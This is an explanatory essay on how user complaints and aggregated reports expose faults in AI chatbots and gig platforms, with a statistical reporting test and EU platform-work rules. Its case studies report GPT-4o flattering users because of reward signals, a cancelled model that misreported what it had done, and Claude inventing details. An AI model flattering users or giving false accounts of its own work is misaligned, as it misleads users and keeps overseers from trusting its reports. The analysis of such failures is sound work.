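OpenAI trains its updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and made other changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

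Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If user ratings make up a tenth of the total, the honest answer gets the higher total, 0.76 to 0.54. If they make up half, the flattering answer does, 0.70 to 0.60. OpenAI did not publish the real weights, and it called its explanation an early assessment.

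Before launch, the new version generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve launches measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, though none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the trial users over the expert testers, and later called this the wrong decision.

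Many users then posted screenshots of the flattery, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article on the episode. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, one user quoted the model as saying "You are divine and chosen". Dai and colleagues describe posts in which it encouraged people to stop taking their medication or agreed that the Earth was flat. Some users had written prompts to provoke such answers, so their posts showed that the model could give them but not how often it did in ordinary use.

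OpenAI watched the reaction for two days. By Sunday 27 April it had decided that the model's behaviour was unacceptable, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company mentions "internal signals" as well as user feedback, so the complaints may not have been its only evidence. But in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it thanked everyone who had spoken up.

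### Why ratings and complaints disagreed

Users' complaints exposed ChatGPT's flattery, which their approval ratings had helped to produce. A rating records whether someone liked an answer when they read it, and people may well press thumbs-up when ChatGPT has just called them brilliant. Someone who posts a screenshot has had time to find the answer strange, and the people who see the post were not themselves flattered. OpenAI concluded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

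Averages can also hide a rare but serious harm. Suppose 10,000 people try a new model and 5,300 prefer it to the old one, three of them because it praised them for giving up their medication. Those three conversations barely affect the overall result of 53 per cent in favour. If one of the three people, or a relative, posts the conversation online, it could attract more attention than the other 9,999 results. Engineers can't use such a post to estimate how often the problem occurs, but it can prompt them to look for it.

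### Three overlapping bugs in Claude

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. Users had made similar complaints by April 2024, when Willison (2024), a software developer who blogs about AI, quoted a reply from Anthropic's Jason Clinton. Clinton said that the model had not changed since its launch and that every server ran the same software. If he was right, the earlier complaints were false alarms, and the company had some reason to doubt the new ones.

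This time the users were right. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traces the problems to three malfunctions in the systems that run its models. The first began on 5 August, when Anthropic's software started sending some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers meant for a coming version that could handle longer texts. At first this affected about 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests, but on 29 August a routine change in how the servers shared their work made the problem much worse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that it affected 16 per cent of requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30 per cent of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong server.

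The other two bugs began on 25 August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The other sometimes removed the most likely next word from the model's options, and it came from a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for a chip. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. The bug could also behave differently when engineers turned on debugging tools.

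Users' reports contradicted each other because people had experienced different bugs, or none. The routing error was also "sticky", meaning that after one message went to the wrong server, the following ones probably did too. Suppose each user sends 100 messages in five conversations of 20. If the error hit 0.8 per cent of messages independently, 55 per cent of users would have at least one message misrouted, usually only one. If it hit 0.8 per cent of whole conversations, only 4 per cent of users would be affected, but typically for 20 messages in a row. One programmer could therefore find Claude unusable while a colleague saw nothing wrong. Customers who reached Claude through Google's cloud service were even less likely to notice the error, which affected fewer than 0.0004 per cent of their requests.

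Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so they barely changed its scores. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's server change. Anthropic wrote that the bugs had created "a confusing mix of reports that didn't point to any single cause". In its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic still credits detailed user reports with helping it identify and isolate the bugs.

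### Later complaints about coding tools

OpenAI carried out a similar investigation that autumn, with a less clear result. Users said that Codex, its programming tool, had declined since mid-September. OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025) reports that engineers found no single large cause but several smaller problems. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and a bug that made the model switch languages mid-sentence affected less than 0.25 per cent of sessions. The engineers also changed the feedback command so that they could trace a complaint to the exact machine that had produced the answer, which let them check even vague complaints about quality.

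In April 2026, after more than a month of complaints about Claude Code, Anthropic published another post-mortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which traces the complaints to three changes. One was made on 4 March, when the company lowered the tool's default effort, which governs how long the model reasons before it answers, because users had complained that it sometimes thought for so long that it seemed to freeze. Other users then complained that the tool had become less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April. The change was a deliberate trade-off, and it shows that acting on complaints can go wrong in much the same way as acting on ratings, because people who were happy with the slower, more careful answers had no reason to write in until they lost them.

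The second change did contain a bug. From 26 March, if a user returned to a session after more than an hour, the software deleted the model's earlier reasoning at every turn instead of just once. Claude kept working, but with less and less record of why it had chosen to do what it was doing. Human reviewers and several kinds of automated test missed the bug, and unrelated internal changes hid it from Anthropic's staff.

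The third change was an instruction, added on 16 April, to write no more than 25 words between steps. Anthropic had tested it for weeks and found no harm. During the investigation, the company ran broader tests, and one showed a 3 per cent drop in performance. The complaints were useful here mainly because they led to this broader testing.

Anthropic thanked the users who had sent feedback through the tool or posted examples its engineers could reproduce. Many users felt the company had taken too long to believe them. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* that the company had at first implied that users were largely to blame, and that some users said they had cancelled their subscriptions.

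Users were better at noticing a decline than at explaining it. An AI director at the chipmaker AMD, named in PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* as Stellar Laurenzo, searched months of logs and concluded that Claude had been getting worse since February. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied on the forum Hacker News (as bcherny) that a display setting could leave the model's reasoning out of saved transcripts, and that this had probably distorted the analysis. But Cherny also mentioned two changes in February that would have affected how much the model reasoned. None of the three changes in the post-mortem began before March, so they can't explain a decline that began in February.

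A complaint can also lead to a fault that it doesn't mention. In November 2025 users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins in the model's answers asked for the word to be included in the check. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175 per cent. The company later found that a reward signal for an optional "Nerdy" personality favoured metaphors about such creatures. That personality wrote 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but produced 66.7 per cent of the mentions of goblins, which works out at about 78 times as many per response as the rest. The habit then spread to answers without the personality. It was mostly harmless, but like the flattery it came from a reward signal, and it hadn't shown up as a drop in any test score.

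### Which faults users notice

The post-mortems give enough dates to compare how long some of these faults lasted.

| Fault | Began | Main fix | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flatters users | 24 April 2025 | 29 April | 5 |
| Claude requests go to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 |
| Claude inserts Thai or Chinese characters | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 |
| Claude Code reasons less by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 |
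| Claude Code loses its earlier reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 |
| Claude Code writes too little between steps | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 |

Users could show flattery and stray Thai characters in a screenshot, and the companies fixed both within just over a week. Faults that made answers somewhat worse in ways that are hard to show took between two weeks and about a month to fix. The last row is an exception, because Anthropic was already investigating when it made that change. Six cases are too few to establish a rule, and some faults were also easier to reverse than others.

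Dai and colleagues argue that the flattery was almost ideally suited to social media because it appeared to affect all kinds of users, was easy to demonstrate and was often funny. Likes and reposts then helped pool reports by showing that many people had the same problem. Dai and colleagues contrast this with Reddit threads from around the same time about people who had developed spiritual delusions, apparently through weeks of conversation with ChatGPT. These threads described far worse harm but did not lead to as quick a correction, probably partly because the problem was more complex and OpenAI could not solve it by restoring an older model. Dai and colleagues suspect that the format also mattered, because long personal stories are less convincing evidence of a pattern than thousands of similar posts.

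Users also notice a change more easily than a problem that was always there. Nolan cites tests by the security company Veracode, in which Claude Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52 per cent of coding tasks and the older Opus 4.1 in 51 per cent. That is a serious weakness in both models, but a programmer who switched from the older model to the newer one would have noticed no decline to complain about.

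### Faults that users like or cannot see

If GPT-4o's flattery had been a little milder, many users would probably have enjoyed it and few would have posted screenshots. User ratings would not have revealed the problem either, because they had helped cause it. Checks before launch matter more than complaint buttons for catching faults that users like. OpenAI has promised to test for sycophancy before future launches and to hold back a model because of its behaviour even when trial users like it.

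People other than the user may never learn that a chatbot was involved. Suppose a recruiter asks one to summarise 200 job applications, and it leaves out an applicant's most recent job. The recruiter doesn't notice the omission and rejects the applicant, who can't rate the answer or post the conversation. A user's friends and relatives are sometimes better placed to notice a problem. Dai and colleagues suggest that a reporting system could accept their accounts too, for example if a chatbot has been telling someone's partner for two weeks that they are a "chosen one".

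Users miss other faults because they lack the skill needed to recognise them. According to Nolan, Dave Kennedy, who runs the security firm TrustedSec, warned that novice programmers would not catch the flaws in Claude's code. One Claude Code user did catch some and sent in five transcripts. Cherny, again writing as bcherny, found that the model had invented details a beginner might have accepted, such as a version number and a list of software packages, at exactly the steps where it had done no reasoning.

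A model that misreports its own work is harder still to catch. Pearl (2026) reports in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* that OpenAI cancelled the release in September 2026, partly because the model was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done. A user who believes a model's false claim to have tested a program has nothing to report until the program fails. OpenAI caught this problem before launch.

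### Repeating the test, or leaving

A chatbot user can investigate a fault much more easily than most platform workers can. Someone who gets a strange answer from ChatGPT can ask the same question again, try it on another model or invite thousands of strangers to try it. An Uber Eats courier can't go back and repeat a failed face check, and a driver sees one price for a trip and never learns what another driver would have been offered. The Indian drivers who looked for streetlights before taking a selfie were unusual because they could repeat the test under different conditions.

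Chatbot answers vary and some bugs come and go, so a user who fails to reproduce a fault has not shown that it is gone. In the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.5 seems to be degraded*, one person could not tell whether OpenAI had fixed the problem, and another had gone back to older models for difficult work.

A driver who needs income from Uber to pay the rent can rarely just leave as that second person did. Because their customers can leave, AI companies have a commercial reason to fix faults that annoy users, which helps explain why these corrections took days or weeks while Uber's drivers waited years. The Codex engineers checked whether user retention varied with the hardware that handled requests, and the results gave some support to their finding that older machines performed worse. But users who leave without complaining don't explain what went wrong, and those who are satisfied with a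 flattering or quietly dishonest model don't leave.

Chatbot users lose most of these advantages when the fault lies in how the company treats their account. In an undated incident report, OpenAI describes complaints from Codex users that their usage limits were running out too fast. It traced some of the complaints to its fraud prevention systems, which had wrongly restricted certain accounts. Those users could see their limits running out, but they could not rerun the fraud check or find out that it had flagged them.

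## What a set of individual reports can prove

Each Codex user whose account OpenAI had wrongly restricted could report what had happened, but a single report proves little about a system. A few hundred reports may show that one group accounts for more of the complaints than its size would suggest, and *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* sets out a method for deciding when this is evidence of greater harm to that group.

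The method compares a group's share of the reports with its share of everyone the system affects. In an invented example, a platform has 10,000 drivers, of whom 2,000 (20 per cent) work mostly at night. If night drivers file 44 of the 100 reports of wrongful lockouts, their share of the reports is 2.2 times their share of the drivers. Whoever runs the test chooses a threshold, β, and the test raises an alarm once there is strong evidence that this ratio exceeds β.

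The calculations below treat 2.2 as the exact ratio, but real data have sampling error. With only 100 reports, the night drivers' long-run share could plausibly be from 34 to 54 per cent, so the ratio could be between 1.7 and 2.7.

### From a share of reports to a risk

Night drivers could be over-represented because the software locks them out more often, or because they complain more readily. To separate these explanations, the researchers define the report-to-incidence ratio, which is the number of reports from a group divided by the number of times the harm occurred to that group. Unlike the reporting rate, it also counts false alarms. In the earlier example of two cities that each sent 50 complaints, the ratio is 0.25 in the city with 200 wrongful lockouts and 1.25 in the city with 40.

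Dividing a group's share of reports by its share of drivers gives the same result as dividing its reports per person by the average for everyone. Night drivers sent 2.2 reports per 100 drivers, and all drivers together sent 1 per 100. A group's reports per person are, in turn, its harms per person multiplied by its report-to-incidence ratio. If the software wrongly locks out 4 in 100 night drivers and they send 0.55 reports per lockout, that makes 2.2 reports per 100 drivers. Over-representation is therefore the product of two factors:

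over-representation = relative risk × over-reporting

Relative risk is the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate. Over-reporting is the group's report-to-incidence ratio divided by the average one. If over-representation is at least β, and over-reporting is at most some factor b, then

relative risk ≥ β ÷ b

In the researchers' example, β is 1.75 and b is 1.25, so the group suffers the harm at least 1.4 times as often as the average. For the night drivers, the result depends on how much they over-report.

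| Night drivers over-report by at most | Their relative risk is at least |
|---|---|
| 1 (no over-reporting) | 2.2 |
| 1.25 | 1.76 |
| 2 | 1.1 |
| 2.5 | 0.88 |

At 1.25, the reports are strong evidence of a problem. At 2, they show only a slightly raised risk, and at 2.5 they are compatible with night drivers being safer than average. Readers can't tell from the reports alone which row applies. Because the average includes the night drivers, the gap between them and everyone else is wider than the table suggests. If night drivers are a fifth of all drivers and face 1.76 times the average risk, the rest face 0.81 times the average, less than half the night drivers' risk.

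The researchers also show how to estimate how common a harm is within a group. Suppose that members who suffered no harm report at the average rate for the whole population, and members who did suffer it report at twice that rate. The group's over-representation would be 1 if nobody in it had suffered the harm and 2 if everybody had, so 1.5 would mean that half had. This estimate requires separate assumptions about true and false reports, which are even harder to check than a single bound.

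### Testing while the reports come in

An ordinary significance test run once on a finished set of data has a fixed probability of a false alarm, say 10 per cent. Rerunning the test after every new report keeps raising the probability of at least one false alarm. The researchers compare several tests that allow for this and recommend one that works like a series of bets.

The test starts with an imaginary £1 and bets that the next report will come from the group. Suppose an overseer accepts 1.25 as the bound on over-reporting and wants to know whether night drivers face any extra risk at all. β is then 1.25, and the question is whether night drivers send more than 25 per cent of the reports. One possible bet multiplies the money by 1.375 if the next report comes from a night driver and by 0.875 if it doesn't. If night drivers send exactly 25 per cent of reports, gains and losses cancel out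 on average:

0.25 × 1.375 + 0.75 × 0.875 = 1

The money tends to shrink if they send fewer and grows if they send 44 per cent. The real test adjusts its bet sizes as reports come in.

Someone who bets at fair odds has at most a one in ten chance of turning £1 into £10, however long they play. A test that raises an alarm when the money reaches £10 therefore has at most a 10 per cent chance of ever raising a false alarm. In the example, the money would typically reach £10 after about 35 reports.

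An overseer will usually want to watch many groups, and if 100 groups each had a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm, several false alarms would be likely. The researchers use a Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 10 per cent among the groups. With 100 groups, each one's bets have to turn £1 into £1,000 before the alarm sounds. Because the money grows by multiplication, the number of reports needed rises much more slowly than the number of groups. The night drivers would need about 106 reports instead of 35.

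The groups need not be demographic. The researchers mention batches of a medicine, and a platform could use phone models or versions of its app, which might lead engineers straight to a malfunction. The test takes longer to flag small groups than large ones with the same over-representation. The 10 per cent limit covers only errors caused by chance in the sequence of reports. If night drivers over-report by a factor of 2 and the overseer has assumed 1.25, the test can correctly find that they are over-represented and the overseer can still draw the wrong conclusion about lockouts.

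### The vaccine and mortgage tests

The researchers tried the method on the American vaccine database VAERS. They replayed the reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination in the order they had arrived. They used government vaccination figures to get the population shares for 29 groups defined by age and sex. They set β at 2, assuming that no group would send mistaken reports at more than twice the average rate of all reports.

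The betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 myocarditis reports across all groups, and boys aged 12 to 17 on 8 May, after 241. Even with β at 3, it needed only 80 and 302 reports. The 8 May flag came two days before regulators authorised a vaccine for 12- to 15-year-olds, so most of the boys in those early reports were presumably 16 or 17.

This is a good result, but the researchers knew in hindsight to look at myocarditis. An overseer in early 2021 might have had to watch a thousand possible side effects, and correcting for that many tests would roughly double the number of reports needed. Myocarditis is also more common in young men even without vaccination, and comparing reports with the vaccinated population doesn't remove that difference. Existing vaccine monitoring usually compares reports with the historical rate of the disease, sometimes group by group, and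 an overseer would need that comparison too before blaming the vaccine.

In the mortgage test, the researchers could check whether the alarms were correct. Two journalists had found racial disparities in American lenders' decisions from 2019, even after allowing for applicants' finances. The researchers used applications made to three of the largest lenders and looked for groups whose members were refused unusually often despite a healthy ratio of debt to income. They tested 115 combinations of race, sex and age. Since nobody had collected complaints from these applicants, the researchers simulated three complaint patterns. The table gives the betting test's averages over 100 random orderings of the reports.

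| Who complains after a refusal | Reports before first alarm (β = 1.2) | True relative risk of flagged group | Reports before first alarm (β = 1.8) | True relative risk of flagged group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly people with healthy finances | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| Everyone | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Mostly people with poor finances | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

Even when most complaints came from people with poor finances, whose refusals were not the harm in question, the flagged groups suffered that harm well above the average rate. The method's guarantee was much weaker. In the third pattern, one group over-reported by a factor of 2.7, so an alarm at β = 1.8 guaranteed only a relative risk of at least 0.67. The test did well because of how refusals happened to be distributed in these data, and it might do worse on another lender's data. A quicker, approximate test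 did worse in the same pattern, where the groups it flagged first at β = 1.6 had an average relative risk of just 1.05.

The simulation was also easier than real life because two applicants with the same finances were equally likely to complain, whatever their race or age. Real applicants differ in how much they trust the authorities and whether they know where to complain.

### How unevenly people report

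The method still works when few people report, as long as the reporting rate is the same in every group. *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?* (Anderson, 2021) used American surveys to show that fraud victims complained to someone beyond family and friends in about 45 per cent of instances. Doctors and patients under-report serious side effects too. A Spanish study, *Incidence of Guillain–Barré Syndrome Following COVID-19 Vaccination and SARS-CoV-2 Infection*, found that only about 28 per cent of the cases of this nerve disorder in the Valencia region's health records had been reported to the region's drug safety centre. If every group reported 28 per cent of its cases and sent no false alarms, no group would over-report relative to the average, and the missing reports would only make the test take longer.

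But groups do differ in how likely victims are to complain, and Raval (2020), in *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?*, measured by how much. When the US Federal Trade Commission takes action against a fraudulent company, it can obtain the company's customer list. Raval, an economist at the commission, compared the victims on these lists with the people who had complained. Relative to their rate of victimisation, heavily Black areas were 44 per cent less likely to complain and heavily Hispanic areas 36 per cent less likely, according to figures from the study quoted in Consumer Action's *New report* (2018). If a heavily Black area and a comparison area sent the same number of complaints per head, the first would have about 1.8 times as many victims per head.

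Complaint totals alone can mislead about how readily people complain and how much fraud they face. In a separate analysis of millions of complaints, Raval found more complaints per head in heavily Black areas and fewer in heavily Hispanic ones. The comparison with victims suggests that residents of heavily Black areas do not complain readily, despite their higher complaint rate, and that heavily Hispanic areas may not have less fraud.

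A deployer could copy this approach. If a platform discovers that a faulty rule has locked out drivers, it can list everyone the rule affected and check which of them had complained. It could then measure over-reporting instead of guessing at it, at least for faults of that kind.

Without a list of victims, duplicate reports can help show how quickly people report problems. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022) analyzes 223,416 requests about street trees that New Yorkers sent to the city's parks department. The first report of a fallen branch shows that the branch exists, and any further reports before an inspector arrives can be used to estimate the reporting rate. Suppose ten branches in a district each wait two days for an inspector after the first report, and five more reports come in during that combined 20 days of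 waiting. People are reporting each branch about once every four days, so a newly fallen branch would typically lie there for four days before anyone reported it.

By this method, the average time before someone first reported a hazardous tree was 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. Some neighbourhoods reported similar problems three times as quickly as others. Those with higher incomes, more graduates and more white residents tended to be faster. The number of problems reported may differ by less than a factor of three, because residents of slower neighbourhoods can still report a problem if it lasts long enough.

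*Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks* (Balachandar, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) combined 9.6 million reports from New Yorkers with just over a million inspection ratings, leaving out inspections that a complaint had prompted. Where inspectors found the same conditions, richer, whiter, more educated and more densely populated neighbourhoods reported more. On real data, ratings predicted by a model that used both reports and inspections correlated 5.3 times as strongly with inspectors' findings as those predicted from reports alone. Even a limited programme of routine inspections can therefore make a large body of complaints much more informative.

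The duplicate method suits faults that several people run into independently, such as a wrong restaurant address in a delivery app, which misdirects one courier after another. A lockout usually has only one witness, so the method doesn't suit it. Liu and colleagues give bed bugs in an apartment as an example of a private problem that their method can't easily handle.

### Harm that raises no alarm

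The bound on relative risk protects against false alarms from groups that complain too much, but a group that complains too little can suffer serious harm without triggering the test. If night drivers faced 1.76 times the average risk but complained half as readily as the average driver, their over-representation would be 0.88 and the overseer would see nothing unusual. So the test can provide evidence that a group is at greater risk, but the absence of an alarm doesn't show that the group is safe.

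The test also can't find a harm spread evenly across groups. If a bug locks out 5 per cent of drivers at random, each group's share of the reports will match its share of the drivers. The flattery that OpenAI removed from ChatGPT seemed to affect all kinds of users, so a comparison between groups could easily have missed it. To detect such a fault, an overseer would need to compare the number of reports with the number from an earlier period or with an expected rate. Neither comparison helps if nobody notices the harm, as when a driver is offered £9 for a trip that should pay £10.

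Over-representation is also hard to detect when a group is very large. If 94 per cent of London's licensed private hire drivers are from ethnic minorities, as their union said, then even if those drivers sent every complaint about face checks, they would be over-represented by a factor of only 1.06. An overseer would have to look at smaller groups within the 94 per cent, or at whether the remaining 6 per cent send unusually few reports.

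The overseer also has to choose the right affected population to count and know each group's share of it. If night drivers work twice as many hours as day drivers, their extra lockouts may just reflect more time in the app. Counting hours instead of drivers would show whether this is so, but the platform holds the data on hours. A union could often estimate how many drivers work at night, but it would struggle to estimate their share of all logged-in hours.

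### A permanent reporting system

Dai and colleagues propose turning this kind of analysis into a standing institution, which they call aggregated individual reporting. The June 2026 version of their proposal has three components. People affected by a particular system report their experiences with it. An administrator combines the reports over time to evaluate how the system behaves. The administrator then acts on certain results, for instance by withdrawing an update or starting an investigation.

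The administrator could be the company that runs the system, an organisation that uses it, or an outsider such as a regulator or a charity. Dai and colleagues illustrate the second case with a hospital system that collects clinicians' reports about an AI scribe, a program that writes up medical appointments. Clinicians describe errors in their own words, and researchers group similar reports to look for patterns that could endanger patients, such as mistakes with medicines that must be taken on a schedule. The hospital doesn't control the software, but it can warn its staff, and as a customer it has some influence over the maker.

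The scribe example also shows why a statistical test on fixed groups isn't enough. Nobody could have listed every possible error in advance, and free text can reveal kinds of error that a form leaves out. But the results are less certain. The hospital's researchers grouped past reports instead of testing them as they came in, and they have not yet corrected for the differences they saw in how clinicians gave feedback.

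Most existing collections of AI incidents gather news stories about any AI system, whereas this proposal requires many reports about the same one. Anthropic's tool Clio, which sorts conversations with Claude into clusters, covers one system, but it shows how people use Claude generally, not what they chose to complain about. Dai and colleagues know of no public reporting system for AI in mainstream use that meets their definition.

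They acknowledge that people could try to game such a system, as when crowds flood a product with bad reviews. Publishing interim results might encourage more people to report, but it could also lead them to copy the complaint that is getting attention. A group that did this would appear over-represented even if its risk had not changed. One safeguard they list is to verify a subset of the reports. An administrator who chose the subset at random and had the records to check it could estimate how many reports were false alarms, but not how many people had stayed silent.

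Money is another difficulty for outsiders. Foundations fund many independent audits, and the projects often end when the funding does, so they can't detect faults introduced later. Dai and colleagues cite UberCheats, a browser extension that has disappeared, and the predecessor of FairFare, whose data may never have been used.

### What a count of incidents leaves out

News stories about AI failures are easier to collect than reports from affected people, and two public databases compile them. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) found 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database and 9,218 in the OECD's monitor, which also listed 5,312 "hazards" that could have led to harm. The paper argues that a raw count combines how often using a system causes harm, how much people use it, and how likely anyone is to notice and report the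 harm.

Their main example is Americans seeking support from chatbots about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The AI Incident Database had two matching incidents for 2024 and 12 for 2025, an apparent sixfold increase. The 12 included three reports of safety tests and three broader stories, such as one about OpenAI's estimate of how many users showed signs of suicidal thinking. Counting the people or chatbots mentioned in each entry, instead of the entries, would have raised the 2025 total to at least 10,000.

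Mengesha and colleagues made their own estimates, mainly from OpenAI's published figures. The number of conversations in which a chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million. The number of conversations in which users sought this kind of support rose faster, from about 4 million to 12 million. The share that went badly therefore fell from 60 to 33 per cent, even though the total amount of harm grew.

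These estimates are rough. The researchers assumed that other companies' chatbots performed like ChatGPT, and they took the share of bad answers from OpenAI's tests on difficult conversations, so 60 per cent is probably too high for ordinary ones. The direction of change is more reliable, because an error that inflates both years' estimates by the same factor cancels out when the years are compared, just as equal under-reporting cancels out in a comparison between groups. After allowing for uncertainty, the researchers found only a 59 per cent probability that use had grown while harm per conversation had fallen.

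A platform's complaint total also needs to be adjusted for the number of drivers. If lockout complaints rise by half while the number of drivers doubles, complaints per driver have fallen by a quarter. The fraud software may have improved, or the new drivers may not yet know how to complain.

Press attention affects the count at several points. Before an incident enters a database, someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, keep a record and disclose it, and the database's editors or software have to find the story and accept it. If each of the six steps lost half of the cases, fewer than 2 in 100 would get through. A shocking chatbot answer in English is much more likely to get through than a credit score's hidden penalty for certain postcodes in a country whose language few contributors read. Coverage can also inflate the count. The OECD's software groups stories over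 four days, so a follow-up article published a week later may appear as a new incident.

Mengesha and colleagues therefore treat the databases as a minimum count of harms, much as successful appeals give a minimum count of wrongful removals. They recommend surveys and data from the companies for harms too private or too widely spread to make the news.

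## European rules that widen or narrow the channel

Few of the companies in these cases handed over their records willingly. How much a European driver can demand from them in December 2026 depends on where the driver works. A new EU law gives platform workers much stronger rights, but most member states have not yet adopted the national rules to put it into effect. Britain has loosened some of its data protection rules, and the European Commission wants to limit access requests.

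### What the Platform Work Directive requires

The EU adopted Directive 2024/2831, the Platform Work Directive, in October 2024 and gave member states until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. Its rules on software protect both employees and self-employed workers, and cover simple rule-based programs as well as AI.

Under Article 9, a platform must tell workers which automated systems affect them, what main factors those systems consider and how much each factor matters. The rule covers systems that set the price of individual jobs. Workers must receive the information by their first working day, and their representatives get a more detailed version before the platform introduces or changes a system. Glovo's couriers in Florence would have been entitled to know how much customers' feedback counted towards their score. Workers can also require the platform to send the data their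 work generates, including ratings, directly to a third party such as a union. The GDPR's portability right is narrower because it covers only data the person provided.

Article 10 requires platforms to evaluate, at least every two years, how their automated decisions affect workers, including whether those decisions treat workers equally. Workers' representatives take part and receive the results. If a platform has more than 250 workers in the country, it must pay for an expert to help the representatives when they need one. But the platform carries out the evaluation itself, and a bug that appears a month afterwards could last almost two years, until the next evaluation, if nobody complains.

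Only a person may decide to restrict, suspend or close an account. Uber would have broken this rule when its software suspended drivers for suspected fraud, even briefly, before anyone had looked at their cases. The platform must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. If the worker asks for a review, the platform has two weeks to reply in writing. When a decision has violated the worker's rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks, or pay compensation if it can't. It must also prevent similar decisions, if necessary by changing the software or switching it off. The Australian tribunal's orders, by contrast, each restored one worker's account.

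The directive's right to an explanation also covers decisions that software supported but did not make. Under this rule, even the driver who lost the Amsterdam case because Uber had held an interview could have demanded an explanation.

A human reviewer can still approve the software's decision without checking it. The directive requires reviewers to have the training and authority to overrule such decisions, and protects them from punishment for doing so. It does not specifically require platforms to disclose how often reviewers overrule the software.

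### Protection from retaliation

Some drivers in Colorado were reluctant to share their pay records even after repeated invitations. The GDPR has no specific rule against punishing someone who makes an access request, but the directive requires states to protect workers and their representatives from adverse treatment after a complaint or lawsuit. It also requires states to forbid platforms from dismissing or deactivating people for using their rights under it. If a deactivated worker presents facts that suggest retaliation, the platform must prove that it had another reason.

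This shift in the burden of proof applies to dismissals and their equivalents. A platform could retaliate less openly by offering a driver fewer trips, which the driver might mistake for a fall in demand. To prove retaliation, the driver would need records from before and after the complaint, and ideally those of colleagues who had not complained.

Two other provisions make organising safer. Platforms may not process personal data to predict whether someone will exercise rights such as joining a union or taking collective action, and they must let workers contact one another privately through the platform's own systems. Shipt's organisers had to look for colleagues on social media, where they probably reached a disproportionate number of unhappy workers. A channel open to every worker on the platform could produce a more balanced sample.

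### Which states met the deadline

Haász (2026) reports in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* that only four of the 27 member states adopted the necessary laws in time. The four appear to be Italy, Estonia, Slovakia and Lithuania. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, counted only Italy, Estonia and Slovakia, and found that about half of the other 24 states were debating bills. They estimate that about 43 million people in the EU work through apps.

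The European Commission has urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). Unions also worry about what the late laws will contain, and warn that some countries plan to weaken existing labour law (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*).

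The delay matters because a directive binds states, and workers generally can't enforce it against a private company until national law gives it effect. The Netherlands, where Uber has its European base and drivers won their main court victories, is not among the four. Dutch judges must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can. This may help drivers where Dutch law is vague, but it doesn't allow judges to impose a two-week deadline for reviews.

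### The AI Act and its postponed duties

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classifies several kinds of workplace AI as high-risk, including systems that decide on dismissals, allocate tasks according to people's behaviour or monitor their performance. Article 26 requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before using such a system. Organisations must also tell people when a high-risk system makes, or helps to make, decisions about them. They only have to disclose that they are using the system, so a driver would not learn from this notice why the system had flagged him.

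Article 86 goes further by letting people significantly harmed by a decision ask for a clear explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. As under the directive, this applies even if a person made the final decision. But the right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide one.

Article 85 of the EU AI Act lets anyone complain about a breach to the authority that supervises AI products. The authority must take complaints into account when it decides what to investigate, but the Act gives the complainant no right to a decision. Raji and colleagues proposed an incident reporting system that would go further, with repeated complaints triggering an audit.

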